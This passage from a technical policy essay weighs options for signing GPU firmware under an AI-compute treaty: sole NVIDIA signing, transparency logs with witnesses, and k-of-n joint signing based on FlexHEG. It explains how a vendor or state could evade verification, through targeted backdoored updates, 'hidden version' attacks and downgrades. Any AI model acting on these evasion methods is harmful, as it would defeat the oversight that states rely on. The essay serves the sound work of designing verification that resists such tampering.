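Operators who have kept up with updates are probably past that point. NVIDIA's July 2026 release for its own DGX H100 and H200 servers contains version 1.9.0 of the GPU tray package, whose file name suggests it was built in October 2025. The two numbering schemes appear to be the same. If they are, and states wanted to agree on firmware 1.7.1 today, many Hopper boards officially couldn't return to it.

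NVIDIA has not made public how it enforces the rule. "Not supported" could mean that the hardware rejects the old firmware, or only that NVIDIA hasn't tested the combination and won't help if it fails.

Some evidence suggests that the hardware could refuse old firmware. Hopper has fuses that revoke old microcode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides describe these fuses as set at manufacture, so they would not affect boards already sold. However, the memory repairs show that NVIDIA can burn at least some Hopper fuses later. The external root of trust may also be able to reject an old package before the GPU starts, since the engineer in the SEC2 forum thread described it as the root of trust for updates to flash. If NVIDIA does burn a revocation fuse, the list verifier might detect this, because the GPU measures those fuses.

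Other evidence fits a softer limit on downgrades. NVIDIA's DGX H100/H200 update guide lists a procedure called "Forcing a Firmware Downgrade", so NVIDIA allows at least some downgrades on these servers. Version limits can also have causes unrelated to security. NVIDIA warns on its *Known Issues* page that certain VBIOS updates on the Blackwell-based DGX B200 can fail unless the operator installs an intermediate version first, because the old and new data structures are incompatible.

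NVIDIA has set similar limits on neighboring parts. On the DGX H100/H200, attempts to return the retimers (chips that clean up and resend signals between components) to an earlier package now fail. NVIDIA calls this a design limitation and says both packages contain the same retimer firmware version, so a comparison of version numbers can't be the cause. NVIDIA's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* rule out downgrading ConnectX-8 network cards below version 40.45.1020. Neither case shows how the HGX rule works, but the retimer failures show that a downgrade can be blocked and not just trigger a warning.

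The states could settle the question by experiment before choosing a version. They would take a board that has run 1.8.0 and try to install 1.7.1 with NVIDIA's tool. If the tool rejected the old image, they would write it directly into the flash memory. If the board then started normally, the limit would be only in the update process. If it did not start, the block would be in the external root of trust or in the GPU, and might be permanent. They should use a board they are willing to lose, and repeat the test for each GPU model that the agreement covers.

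## The case for leaving the vendor as sole signer

NVIDIA alone signs the firmware for its GPUs today, and the simplest course for two states would be to leave it that way. They would build their agreement around the company's ordinary releases and rely on its interest in keeping those releases trustworthy.

The most practical reason to leave the vendor as sole signer is that it can fix bugs quickly. Suppose someone finds a bug that lets host software reset the compute counter. NVIDIA can write, test and sign a fix without asking anyone, so a signed image could be ready within days. Any additional signer would first have to receive the code, understand it and agree to it. Judging by their release numbers, NVIDIA's six scheduled packages for its DGX H100 and H200 servers came out about three months apart on average, but an emergency fix wouldn't have to wait for the next one. The operator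 would still have to install it.

NVIDIA also knows hardware that almost nobody else can examine. For example, customers needed NVIDIA's advisory to learn that the failed checks after its memory repairs were harmless. A second signer without that knowledge might approve a bad fix or hold up a good one.

A sole signer is also easy to blame. If a deceptive firmware image had a valid NVIDIA signature, any customer could verify that it came from NVIDIA or from someone with a stolen key. If several parties had signed it, each could claim to have relied on the others' review. But before anyone can be blamed, someone has to keep a copy of the image and work out what it does, which is harder when the firmware is encrypted, as at least some of NVIDIA's is.

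The commercial argument builds on this accountability. A vendor that cares only about money should refuse to sign a dishonest update if

$p \times L > G$,

where $p$ is the chance that someone exposes the update, $L$ is the business the vendor would then lose, and $G$ is what it gains by signing, including any penalty it avoids. If exposure would cost $100 billion in future sales and has a 5% chance of happening, the vendor should turn down any offer below $5 billion. $L$ could be very large for NVIDIA because it sells to customers all over the world, and all of them would have reason to worry about the same key.

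### NVIDIA's statement on back doors

NVIDIA made a similar argument in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a reply to proposals for hardware that could disable GPUs remotely and to suspicions that such controls already exist. According to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025), David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote it after a Chinese regulator summoned the company. NVIDIA published it in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. This suggests that even an unproven suspicion worries the company, as the commercial argument would predict.

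In the statement, NVIDIA denies that its chips contain back doors, kill switches or spyware, and says they never will. Its main argument against hidden controls is that outsiders would find and use them, making them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". NVIDIA also warns that such controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", which extends the commercial argument from one company to the whole U.S. technology industry.

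NVIDIA cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip from a 1993 US National Security Agency initiative. The government was meant to have access through key escrow, in which someone keeps copies of users' keys for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the mere existence of government access put users off. NVIDIA contrasts this with Spectre and Meltdown, two CPU vulnerabilities that governments and industry worked quickly to eliminate. It also argues that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them, though it doesn't name the law.

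On updates, NVIDIA writes only that it supports timely patching "with the user's knowledge and consent". It sets no deadline for patches and doesn't commit there to publishing what each one changes. Requiring consent gives some protection to the prover, who is the user, but none to the verifier. If NVIDIA and the prover agreed on a dishonest update, it would still have the user's full knowledge and consent.

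NVIDIA's reasoning is also in tension with sole signing. The company condemns "single-point controls" and recommends layers of safeguards, so that no single vulnerability can compromise a system. The signing key is arguably such a single point. Its holder can use an ordinary firmware release to add a kill switch to a chip that shipped without one. Even if NVIDIA's denial is true of today's chips, it gives a verifier little assurance about next month's firmware.

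### What NIST asks of the signer

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers firmware updates for devices including GPUs in its *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Special Publication 800-193). NIST released a public draft in May 2017 and the final version a year later, which it announced in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018).

Under the draft guidance, an authorized entity must sign every update, "usually the device manufacturer, the platform manufacturer or a trusted third party". NVIDIA's present arrangement fits this, but so would one in which another body signed.

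The draft also distinguishes authenticating an update from authorizing it. Authentication confirms where the image came from and that nobody has altered it, normally using the manufacturer's key. Authorization is permission to install the image, which normally comes from the device's owner. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the company handles authentication, the operator handles authorization, and a treaty verifier has no role in either.

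NIST makes the vendor responsible for roots of trust. A device has to rely on such a component partly because "its misbehavior cannot be detected". This supports having one accountable party, but it also shows a weakness in that idea, since nobody can hold a vendor accountable for undetectable misbehavior.

Two of the draft's rules on installing firmware matter for a treaty:

- The update mechanism must provide rollback protection, but NIST leaves room for controlled rollback, because an update may turn out to be faulty.
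- A device may accept an update without the usual signature check if someone proves that they are physically present, for example by pressing a dedicated button. NIST warns that this leaves the device open to rogue administrators.

The second rule would be dangerous here because the prover's own staff work next to the machines. On a GPU with such an override, the prover could install any firmware it liked, no matter who held the signing key. NVIDIA's claim that its GPUs run only firmware it has signed suggests that they have no override, but a verifier should ask NVIDIA to confirm this.

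NIST wrote the guidance to protect a device's owner from malware and other attacks, and assumes that the owner can rely on the vendor. Nertney and Mandakolathur are more cautious in their white paper for NVIDIA. They write that a machine's owner has "implicitly trusted" the hardware vendors until running attestation, which they present as the way to check that trust. But attestation can't expose a dishonest release if the expected values come from NVIDIA's own manifests.

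### New rules for chips already installed

Sole signing also appeals to people who design AI treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of high-performance AI chips in the world in the low millions. Rules that require new chips would take more than a year to cover most of the world's AI computing power, because the old chips would have to be replaced. A firmware update can change chips that are already installed, and NVIDIA already has the signing key and the means of distribution.

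One possible measure is firmware that permits only approved functions. It might block training across more than 16 GPUs, or allow training only of models that an international authority has approved. The vendor would distribute it as an update with rollback protection.

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as "Medium", meaning that it needs some new technology that a team of fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They estimate that designing and implementing it would take two to five years, assuming political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

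Their main caveat is that they assume the opponent is a state that has the chips and may spend billions of dollars on getting around the rules. They expect that restrictions on existing hardware could be very difficult to make robust against such a state, especially without licenses that expire. They also think the H100 appears to have rollback protection, but that it probably isn't secure enough for this purpose, so new chips might be necessary after all. NVIDIA's own security goals don't resolve this problem, since Nertney and Mandakolathur include software rollback among the attacks that confidential computing should resist but exclude sophisticated physical attacks.

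Scher and Thiergart's estimates also depend on whether the rule lists permitted or forbidden operations. A list of permitted operations, such as running one named model on one type of server, gets the same Medium rating and 2 to 5 years. A list of forbidden operations gets a Low rating and 2 to 15 years. To forbid training, for instance, the chip might have to recognize backpropagation, the step that works out how to adjust a model. Backpropagation is mathematically similar to permitted work, and they think recognizing it may be impossible.

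An expiring license would let a chip work for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations. A regulator or the other state would sign each license with its own key, and someone could deliver it on a physical drive to a data center with no internet connection. This would give the regulator or state some control of its own, but NVIDIA would still sign the firmware that checks the license and could sign a version that skipped the check.

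The table compares some of Scher and Thiergart's estimates.

| Measure | Feasibility | Time to design and implement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware limited to approved functions | Medium | 2–5 years | Resisting a state that has the chips |
| Firmware licenses on current chips | Medium | 1–3 years | "Very unlikely to be secure against state actors" without additions such as cameras |
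| A separate security processor beside the chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure | Medium | 2–5 years | Building a processor and enclosure that both states trust |
| Slow network links between small groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | Training methods that need less communication |

These numbers weaken the claim that vendor updates are the quickest route. Although an update takes minutes to install on a server, designing restrictions that a determined state can't get around takes years. The estimate for restrictive firmware is no shorter than the one for adding a new processor. Slow network links get a better rating and need only networking equipment, inspections and cameras, with no firmware from the vendor. Licenses on current chips could come sooner than the other firmware measure, so a vendor update may be most useful as a stopgap in data centers that inspectors already watch.

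Treaty firmware with rollback protection also conflicts with NVIDIA's statement. The company accepts optional software that the user controls but rejects permanent controls that the user can't remove, and the firmware looks more like the second kind. The states would have agreed to it openly, so NVIDIA's objection to secret controls would not apply, but its objection to controls "beyond user control" still would. If NVIDIA has built its reputation on refusing such controls, the states can't assume it will readily supply them.

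### When the commercial incentive fails

The main objection to sole signing is that fear of losing customers restrains a company much more than it restrains a state. An order from the home government during a war or a crisis would raise $G$, because refusing could bring legal penalties. It would also lower $p$ if the order was secret and the vendor sent the altered image to only a few sites. $L$ might shrink too, since two countries close to war have probably stopped trading in AI chips, and customers in allied countries may forgive a company that had no choice. NVIDIA could therefore sign the altered image under such an order even if its statement was sincere.

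Even in peacetime, the vendor's incentives may not favour the verifier. A prover that buys hundreds of thousands of GPUs brings a vendor more revenue than an inspection body that buys a few for testing. A treaty that limits training could also reduce demand for the vendor's chips. Exposure would still harm the vendor, but its commercial interest differs from the verifier's interest in accurate reports.

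A supporter of sole signing can reply that the verifier doesn't need to rely on the vendor's motives, because it can keep its own list of hashes and refuse any firmware version not on it. This works well against an update changed after the agreement. The list also raises $p$, since an unfamiliar hash gives people a reason to ask questions. It doesn't protect against a function hidden in the agreed firmware, a certified key without a real chip, or an altered boot ROM.

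Refusing an update also carries a risk, which is greatest when the update is most urgent. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the agreed firmware, $H_1$, that lets the prover forge reports. NVIDIA signs a fix, $H_2$, three days later, but the verifier needs 60 days to examine it. If the prover stays on $H_1$ in the meantime, its GPUs will keep passing the check, but the verifier can no longer trust their reports. If the prover installs $H_2$, the verifier has to accept reports from code that nobody outside NVIDIA has examined. A list verifier therefore gains little from the vendor's speed, because it can't safely use a fix until it has finished its own review.

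The states could agree on interim measures for those 60 days. For example, inspectors could visit more often, since Scher and Thiergart think more physical access can often substitute for technical methods, or the prover could switch off the affected GPUs, at considerable cost. Either measure becomes harder to sustain the longer the review takes. The length of the review depends largely on whether NVIDIA lets the verifier's engineers read the firmware, which sole signing does not require it to do.

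## The case for publishing every signed firmware image in a log

A vendor that signs firmware alone can prepare two versions of an update, then send the genuine one to most customers and an altered one to a single country. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017) calls the altered version a targeted backdoor. It has a valid signature and reaches only the victim, so other customers have no chance to notice it.

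A firmware transparency log would make such an update visible. The log is a public, append-only record of every firmware image the vendor signs, and verifiers or chips reject any image that isn't in it. The vendor keeps its signing key and can still release a fix without anyone's approval.

### From image hashes to a signed tree head

Some suppliers already publish firmware hashes on ordinary web pages. For example, Supermicro's *GPU Firmware for AS-A126GS-TNMR* lists the SHA-256 hash of a package for AMD's MI350 and MI355 GPUs so that customers can check their download. But whoever runs such a page could later replace the hash, or show one visitor a different hash from everyone else. A transparency log uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one, to make both detectable.

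Suppose the log contains four images with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$. The log hashes them in pairs, then hashes the two results together:

$h_{12} = \text{hash}(h_1, h_2)$

$h_{34} = \text{hash}(h_3, h_4)$

$\text{root} = \text{hash}(h_{12}, h_{34})$

Changing any image would change its hash and every hash above it, up to the root, so each root matches only one list of images. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce a tree head.

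An inclusion proof shows that a particular image is in the tree. For the third image, the proof consists of $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The checker hashes its own copy of the image to get $h_3$, combines that with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and combines the result with $h_{12}$. If this gives the root in the tree head, the image is in the log. To fake the proof, someone would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

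Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of $2^{20}$ images, or 1,048,576, has 20 levels above the entries, so a proof needs 20 hashes. Google uses 32-byte SHA-256 hashes in its log for Pixel phones, and at that size the proof takes

$20 \times 32 = 640$ bytes.

The full list of hashes would take more than 33 million bytes. A log for GPU firmware alone would probably be much smaller. With 1,000 images, a proof would need only 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, which the vendor could easily ship alongside a firmware image of several megabytes.

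The checker also needs to know that the operator hasn't rewritten older entries. A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose four more images join the first four, and $h_{5678}$ is the combined hash of the new ones. Then

$\text{new root} = \text{hash}(\text{old root}, h_{5678})$,

and the proof is just $h_{5678}$. A checker that saved the old root can do the calculation and compare. If the operator had removed or altered one of the first four images, the old root would no longer fit. The proof needs more hashes when the old log's size is not a power of two, but for a million entries it never needs more than 21.

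Some users of the log can leave consistency checks to others. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* calls the consistency proof optional for phone owners because third parties perform it continually. In Hof and Carle's design, third parties called monitors download every new entry, recompute the tree and raise an alarm if something looks wrong.

Some logs also issue a signed promise to add an entry later. Apple gives the logs it accepts for web certificates up to 24 hours to keep such a promise. For firmware, a checker should require the inclusion proof rather than a promise, because an operator could otherwise install an image within minutes based on a promise that the log never kept.

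### Two histories and the witnesses

An inclusion proof only shows that an image is in the tree whose root the checker received. A dishonest log operator could maintain two trees, giving the prover's chips the head of a tree that includes the altered image and everyone else the head of a tree that doesn't. The proofs from both trees would verify. Apple's rules for web certificate logs forbid conflicting views of the tree, but forbidding them doesn't help anyone detect them.

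Independent witnesses can prevent this. Each witness remembers the last tree head it co-signed, and before signing a new one it demands a consistency proof from the old head to the new. Once the histories diverge, an honest witness can sign only one of them. Checkers then accept a tree head only if it has signatures from at least $k$ of $n$ witnesses. For two conflicting heads to pass, at least

$2k - n$

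witnesses must have signed both. With seven witnesses and five required signatures, the operator would have to corrupt three witnesses. With four required signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough.

For a treaty, each state could choose some of the witnesses, and the states could agree on others from neutral countries. The work is light, because a witness checks a few hundred bytes at a time and never sees the firmware. NVIDIA should also find witnesses acceptable, because it would not have to show them any trade secrets. A witness does not vouch for the firmware's safety, whereas under joint signing the other parties would have to approve the update itself.

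Software developers have built several versions of such a log. Hof and Carle describe CHAINIAC, a system by Nikitin and colleagues in which witnesses co-sign software releases and some of them also check that the program matches its source code. Hof and Carle's own design uses cross-logging, in which the log submits its tree heads to a second log run by a different operator, where monitors can find conflicting tree heads. This requires less cooperation between operators than collecting signatures from a group.

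Sigsum is a newer log built around the same concern. In October 2024, one of its developers, who posts as kfreds, described it as "a transparency log with distributed trust assumptions" and said it came from four years of working out which parts of a log are essential and how to minimize the ways to attack each one. The developer also works on system transparency, which applies logging to the software running on a server.

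### What the log can prevent

If checkers reject unlogged images and enough witnesses are honest, nobody can get an altered image accepted without publicly revealing its hash. A log therefore prevents secret updates aimed at a single country's chips, though it doesn't stop a bad update that is logged openly. This holds even if someone steals the signing key, and Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) gives that as one reason for the Pixel log. An attacker with the key could sign an image but would have to either leave it out of the log or expose it.

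The log would help the manifest verifier most. NVIDIA could no longer quietly replace a manifest under an old version number, because the log would show both images. The list verifier already rejects anything not on its list, so it would use the log mainly when considering an update, to check that the vendor has publicly acknowledged the image it received.

But a log entry doesn't show which chips will receive the image. Hof and Carle describe a "hidden version" attack that exploits this. The attacker prepares a malicious version 1.2.1 and a clean version 1.3.0, and logs both correctly. The attacker then offers 1.2.1 only to the victim, and everyone else gets 1.3.0 immediately afterwards. Version 1.2.1 stays in the log, but few people other than the victim will ever look at it.

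Hof and Carle would counter this with a minimum time between updates, either by releasing on a fixed schedule or by raising an alarm when two updates to one package come close together. An extra package would stand out against NVIDIA's roughly quarterly releases for its DGX servers. But NVIDIA sells many products and sometimes has to fix urgent bugs, so it could plausibly explain an extra image. Monitors would therefore have to find out who received each unusual release.

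### Checks by the chip, the driver or the verifier

The check would be strongest if the chip itself performed it. On the Go package site pkg.go.dev, Google's developers describe their goal as a system in which a device can't install or start firmware unless it is discoverable through a verifiable log. The proof and the co-signed tree head could come with the image, so the chip would not need a network connection.

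To check that a firmware image is in the log, the chip would need the public keys of the log and its witnesses, stored where the vendor can't later replace them. NVIDIA can't add this check to the boot ROM of GPUs that are already installed. It could add the check to the FSP's updatable firmware and apply it to the GSP images that the FSP starts, but it could also sign another FSP image without the check. A verifier would then have to notice that the FSP hash had changed.

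The driver or the update tool could do the check instead. This would protect a prover that fears a hostile update from the vendor's home government, because its staff could refuse to install any unlogged image. It wouldn't protect the verifier, because the prover controls those programs and could turn off the check.

The verifier can check firmware against the log without any change to the chip. It accepts the GPU's attestation only if the measurements match a log entry. Unlogged firmware could still run, but the verifier would reject its reports. For this to work, each entry has to contain the values that the GPU reports. The hash of a downloadable zip file, like the one on Supermicro's page, would not be enough.

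NVIDIA's manifests already contain the firmware hashes a log would need, so an inspection body could probably start one without NVIDIA's cooperation. The body would download every manifest, add it to a Merkle tree and have witnesses co-sign the tree heads. If NVIDIA served a special manifest to one verifier, that manifest would be missing from the log. NVIDIA could make logging harder by restricting access to its manifest service. The log would also contain only hashes, so nobody could use it to examine the firmware itself.

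No vendor appears to have documented an AI accelerator that requires proof of logging before it starts firmware. Alibaba Cloud's confidential computing instructions, for example, describe only the usual comparison with the vendor's reference values.

### Logs in use

The web adopted transparency logs before firmware did. Under Certificate Transparency, public logs record the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections, so the owner of a site can spot a certificate that someone else obtained for it. In 2017 Hof and Carle adapted the idea to Debian, a version of Linux whose users install software from a central archive. They logged the source code as well as the release information, and tested the system by replaying more than 3,000 real updates from a two-year period. They also found numerous irregularities in the updates during the replay.

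Later systems connected public records with attestation. An early step was Meta's system for training AI models on data that stays on people's phones, which Huba, Nguyen and colleagues tested across nearly 100 million devices (*PAPAYA*, 2021). Part of the system ran inside protected hardware on a server. Each phone checked that part's integrity and configuration before sending it the secret needed to unmask the phone's contribution. Cloud AI services now follow the same order, and several have added a log.

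Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, comes closest to what a treaty would need. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the log records measurements of all code that runs on the servers. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a logged release can read it. A server running unlogged code can still start, but it can't read the requests. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. The images include the unencrypted bootloader and firmware of the Secure Enclave (Apple's security processor).

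Outsiders examine Apple's system, and one researcher received $150,000 for finding a flaw in it, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026). But Apple writes both the server software and the software on the user's device that checks it, and a treaty verifier would want to write its own checker.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, where it runs on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple applies its transparency guarantee to every component "from firmware through the host and guest OS stacks to application code" and promises to publish all binaries. Read literally, this would include the GPU firmware. But Apple did not say that NVIDIA's firmware hashes were in the log or that NVIDIA would release readable images, and it planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. *Powering the next era of Confidential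 AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) is more specific about the host computers, for which Apple and Google built an open-source software stack that outsiders can inspect.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. A similar ledger of GPU identity keys could serve as the inventory a verifier needs to catch certified keys that belong to no real chip. For sensitive components, Apple requires attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, which makes it harder for any single company to arrange a false report. This requirement offers less protection against a government, because the hardware suppliers Apple names (Google, Intel and NVIDIA) are all American.

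WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI models on users' messages with AMD and NVIDIA hardware. According to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the app checks the server's measurements against a third-party log before it connects. Cloudflare keeps the log, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), so Meta does not operate the log that records its own software. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reports that the log also covers revocation lists and the identities of authorized hosts.

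An audit of that system shows how a working log can still leave gaps. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Several of the findings in Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* would matter for a treaty:

- The component running the AI models did not verify the NVIDIA GPU's attestation, so the log gave no assurance about the GPU.
- The log relied on a single honest party, which is the problem that witnesses address.
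- Entries did not expire. Old software with a known flaw could therefore remain in the log as an apparently valid choice, unless a revocation list or rollback protection excluded it.

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how Meta fixed the noteworthy findings.

Google's log for Pixel phones records a build name and a hash for each factory image from the Pixel 6 onward, according to Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency*, and owners can check their own phones against it. Google also publishes a log for Private AI Compute, a cloud service that runs on its own TPU accelerators, with hashes of server programs added before the programs handle traffic. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed this service for Google in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They concluded that it protected users well against malicious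 insiders, but that Google as an organization could still expose their data. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs and builds the chips. A treaty verifier has the same problem with NVIDIA. At the time of the review, Google had not yet let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence, but planned to.

The infrastructure for server and GPU firmware in general is less developed. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that NVIDIA, Dell, HP and Lenovo had become premier members of the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates from many vendors, including those for GPUs and AI clusters. Such a service could submit every image it receives to a log, but distributing firmware doesn't by itself create a record that nobody can rewrite.

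### Firmware that nobody outside can read

Critics can object that no one can tell from a hash what an image does. Publishing the image doesn't help much where NVIDIA has encrypted it. An image that every customer runs could still contain a function that acts only on certain chips, for example by checking their serial numbers, and the log would show the same hash everywhere. The log also wouldn't show whether someone had used a setting or dormant function that leaves the hash unchanged.

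The log still preserves evidence. If it stores the images as well as the hashes, nobody can later deny releasing a particular version, and an investigator who gets the decryption key years later can examine exactly what the chips ran. Apple publishes its bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware unencrypted, which shows that a vendor can open up some of its most sensitive code. NVIDIA may be less willing because it sells its chips to competitors and might worry about what they could learn from the firmware.

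Confidential review would be a compromise. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data-center hardware, has a program for this called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). It covers devices with updatable firmware, including GPUs and other accelerators (*OCP S.A.F.E. Program*). According to NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To*, a review begins with a threat model, a description of what an attacker might try, and ends with a short report for publication. Reviewers can later assess only the changes in a new release, which should be quicker than starting again.

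The vendor gets a detailed, confidential report, while the reviewer signs the short report. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) cites its review for the memory maker SK hynix as a public example. For parts such as a root of trust or a security processor, IOActive recommends going beyond firmware, ideally by reviewing the chip's design code and testing the chip with physical attacks. If the signed report contained the firmware's hash, a verifier could match that hash to the log entry and to the GPU's measurements.

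A SAFE report would not be enough for a treaty, though. NCC Group says that nobody passes or fails a review, and the framework only gives assurance that a review took place using a common approach. Microsoft says the short reports cover matters such as where the code came from and whether the developers followed secure practices. Treaty reviewers would have to ask whether the compute counter can give a false total, and whether the vendor might have hidden a way to make it do so. The verifier should also choose some of the reviewers, because a reviewer in the vendor's country might be subject to the same secret orders.

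### Reproducible builds without public source code

A reviewer who reads NVIDIA's source code also has to check that the signed image came from that code, because NVIDIA could show the reviewer one program and sign another. A reproducible build makes this check possible. Anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit, and can compare its hash with the one in the log.

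In Hof and Carle's design, the log contains the source code, and monitors rebuild each changed package. If the result doesn't match the program the archive built, the archive is at fault. If it does match but the source contains a backdoor, the maintainer who signed the source is at fault. Trail of Bits rated the lack of reproducible images in WhatsApp's system as a high-severity problem because it hindered outside review.

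NVIDIA doesn't publish the source of its GPU firmware, so ordinary monitors can't compile it and compare the result with the logged image. A few reviewers could instead work in a secure room at NVIDIA, compile the code on a computer they brought, and publish only whether the hashes matched. They can't generate NVIDIA's signature, so they would add it after compiling. For an encrypted image, they would also need to confirm that the encrypted file contains the program they compiled. Everyone else would have to trust the reviewers instead of trusting NVIDIA alone.

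This only works if NVIDIA has made its builds reproducible. Compilers often insert dates, file paths or other details that differ between computers, and removing these takes work. The reviewers would also need the exact compiler NVIDIA used and enough time to check that it doesn't add code of its own.

### Finding a bad update too late

Suppose NVIDIA logs an altered image on March 1, the prover installs it the next day, and reviewers need 60 days to find the false counter. By then the prover has had about two months to train without the reports showing it, and may have finished the model the treaty was supposed to prevent. Apple's 90-day limit for publishing software could leave a similar gap even before outside researchers begin their work.

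The log makes eventual exposure more likely. This may deter a vendor that wants to protect its sales, but probably not a government that mainly wants to gain two months.

A waiting period deals with this more directly. The verifier would accept an image only after it had been in the log for, say, 60 days, and reviewers would get access at the start of the wait. If they found a problem, the verifier could refuse the image before accepting any reports from it. A chip could also enforce the wait, even without a reliable clock, by requiring a co-signed tree head that includes the image, a second tree head dated at least 60 days later, and a consistency proof between them. Nobody could produce the second head early unless enough witnesses signed a false date.

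The waiting period also delays legitimate fixes, as a list verifier's own review does. NVIDIA could shorten the delay by giving reviewers the code before it logs the image, and reviewers who already know the old version might need only a few days for a small change. An automatic exception for emergencies would be dangerous, because a vendor acting under orders could label its altered image an emergency fix.

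## The case for requiring several parties to sign

A transparency log and a waiting period help reviewers catch an altered image, but the vendor's signature alone is still enough to make a chip run it. Under joint signing, the chip would accept an update only with valid signatures from at least $k$ of $n$ named parties, for example three of five. The signers could be the vendor, the two states in the agreement and two neutral bodies. A government that ordered NVIDIA to sign an altered image would still need more signatures, and it could not simply order a foreign state to provide them.

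### Counting signatures

A proposed design called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) includes a worked-out version of this rule. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out. The guarantee processor could prove claims about how the AI chip was used, such as how much computation went into training a model, and block uses that break agreed rules. The design would be open source so that every state could examine it. The group is confident that some version is feasible, but expects early versions to compromise on security.

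The guarantee processor needs firmware updates too, and Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give an algorithm for authorizing them. The processor stores the number $k$ and a list of authorized signers with their public keys. When an update arrives with its signatures, the processor does the following:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the image.
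2. It takes a signature and skips it if the signer is not on the list or has already counted once.
3. It checks the signature against the hash, using that signer's public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid.
4. It repeats this with the remaining signatures and accepts the image as soon as the count reaches $k$.
5. If the signatures run out first, it rejects the image.

Suppose $k$ is 3 and an image arrives with five signatures. State A has signed it twice and the vendor once. The fourth signature comes from a company that isn't on the list, and the fifth is state B's signature on a different image. Only two signers count, state A and the vendor, so the processor rejects the update.

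The signers never have to share a key or meet. Each signs the same hash with a private key that stays in its own building, and the signatures can arrive in any order. But the algorithm only counts signers on a list, so it would count three signers controlled by one government as three separate parties.

### Changing the rules after the chips are built

Petrie and Aarne suggest that the required number of signatures could depend on the type of change. Replacing the whole firmware might take a supermajority, while changing a number within a fixed range might take a smaller majority. If the firmware limited training runs, three of five signers could change the limit within its range, but new code would need four. The processor would have to enforce the distinction strictly, or three signers could pass off new code as a change of settings.

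An update could also change the list of signers. This lets the parties remove a stolen key or add a state that joins later. But anyone who collects enough signatures once could replace the whole list with their own keys and keep control permanently. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many signatures as any other change, and preferably more.

David "Davidad" Dalrymple, who came up with the original FlexHEG concept, wants this flexibility so that control can widen over time. In *flexHEG*, a recorded talk, he calls for "a quorum to change the quorum". One state or a few could run the system at first and admit others later, without making new chips. The chips would have to report their current list of signers, since otherwise the newcomers couldn't tell whether they had received any real power.

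Davidad also wants much faster updates than chip vendors provide today, perhaps one every 10 minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. These would be updates to policies, the rules that the firmware applies, rather than to the firmware itself, which nobody can review in 10 minutes. Signers could agree in advance which policies they would approve in each situation. Signing that fast would probably require keeping keys on computers that are always running, where they are easier to steal than from a safe.

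Operators might not install an update that restricts them. If the states only want reports, this matters little, because the report shows which version is running. If they want chips to enforce new rules, Petrie and Aarne suggest using licenses that expire and that specify a minimum firmware version. Suppose version 6 fixes a flaw in version 5, and the next license requires version 6. A chip with version 5 keeps working until its current license runs out, then stops until someone updates it. With three-month licenses, an operator could ignore the fix for up to three months. Shorter licenses reduce this delay but create more work for the operator.

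An operator could bring the licenses in through a data diode, a link that physically lets data flow in only one direction, so nothing could leak out of the data center. The processor needs a way to measure time. If it counts its own cycles instead of using a secure clock, an operator could leave chips idle and save the unused time for later.

### What three of five signers would achieve

Suppose there are five signers, and each has a 5% chance per year of being compromised, either because someone steals its key or because a government forces it to sign. If these events are independent, the chance that at least three signers are compromised in the same year is

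$\binom{5}{3}(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.0012$,

or about 0.12%. With a single signer it would be 5%, roughly 40 times as high.

Joint signing can also block updates that everyone needs. Suppose each signer refuses a necessary repair 10% of the time, for instance because of a political dispute or an unfinished review. If three of five signatures are required, the repair is blocked when at least three signers refuse. The same formula, with 0.10 in place of 0.05, gives a chance of about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single signer. On these assumptions, three of five is better than one signer in both respects.

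The table shows what happens with other thresholds.

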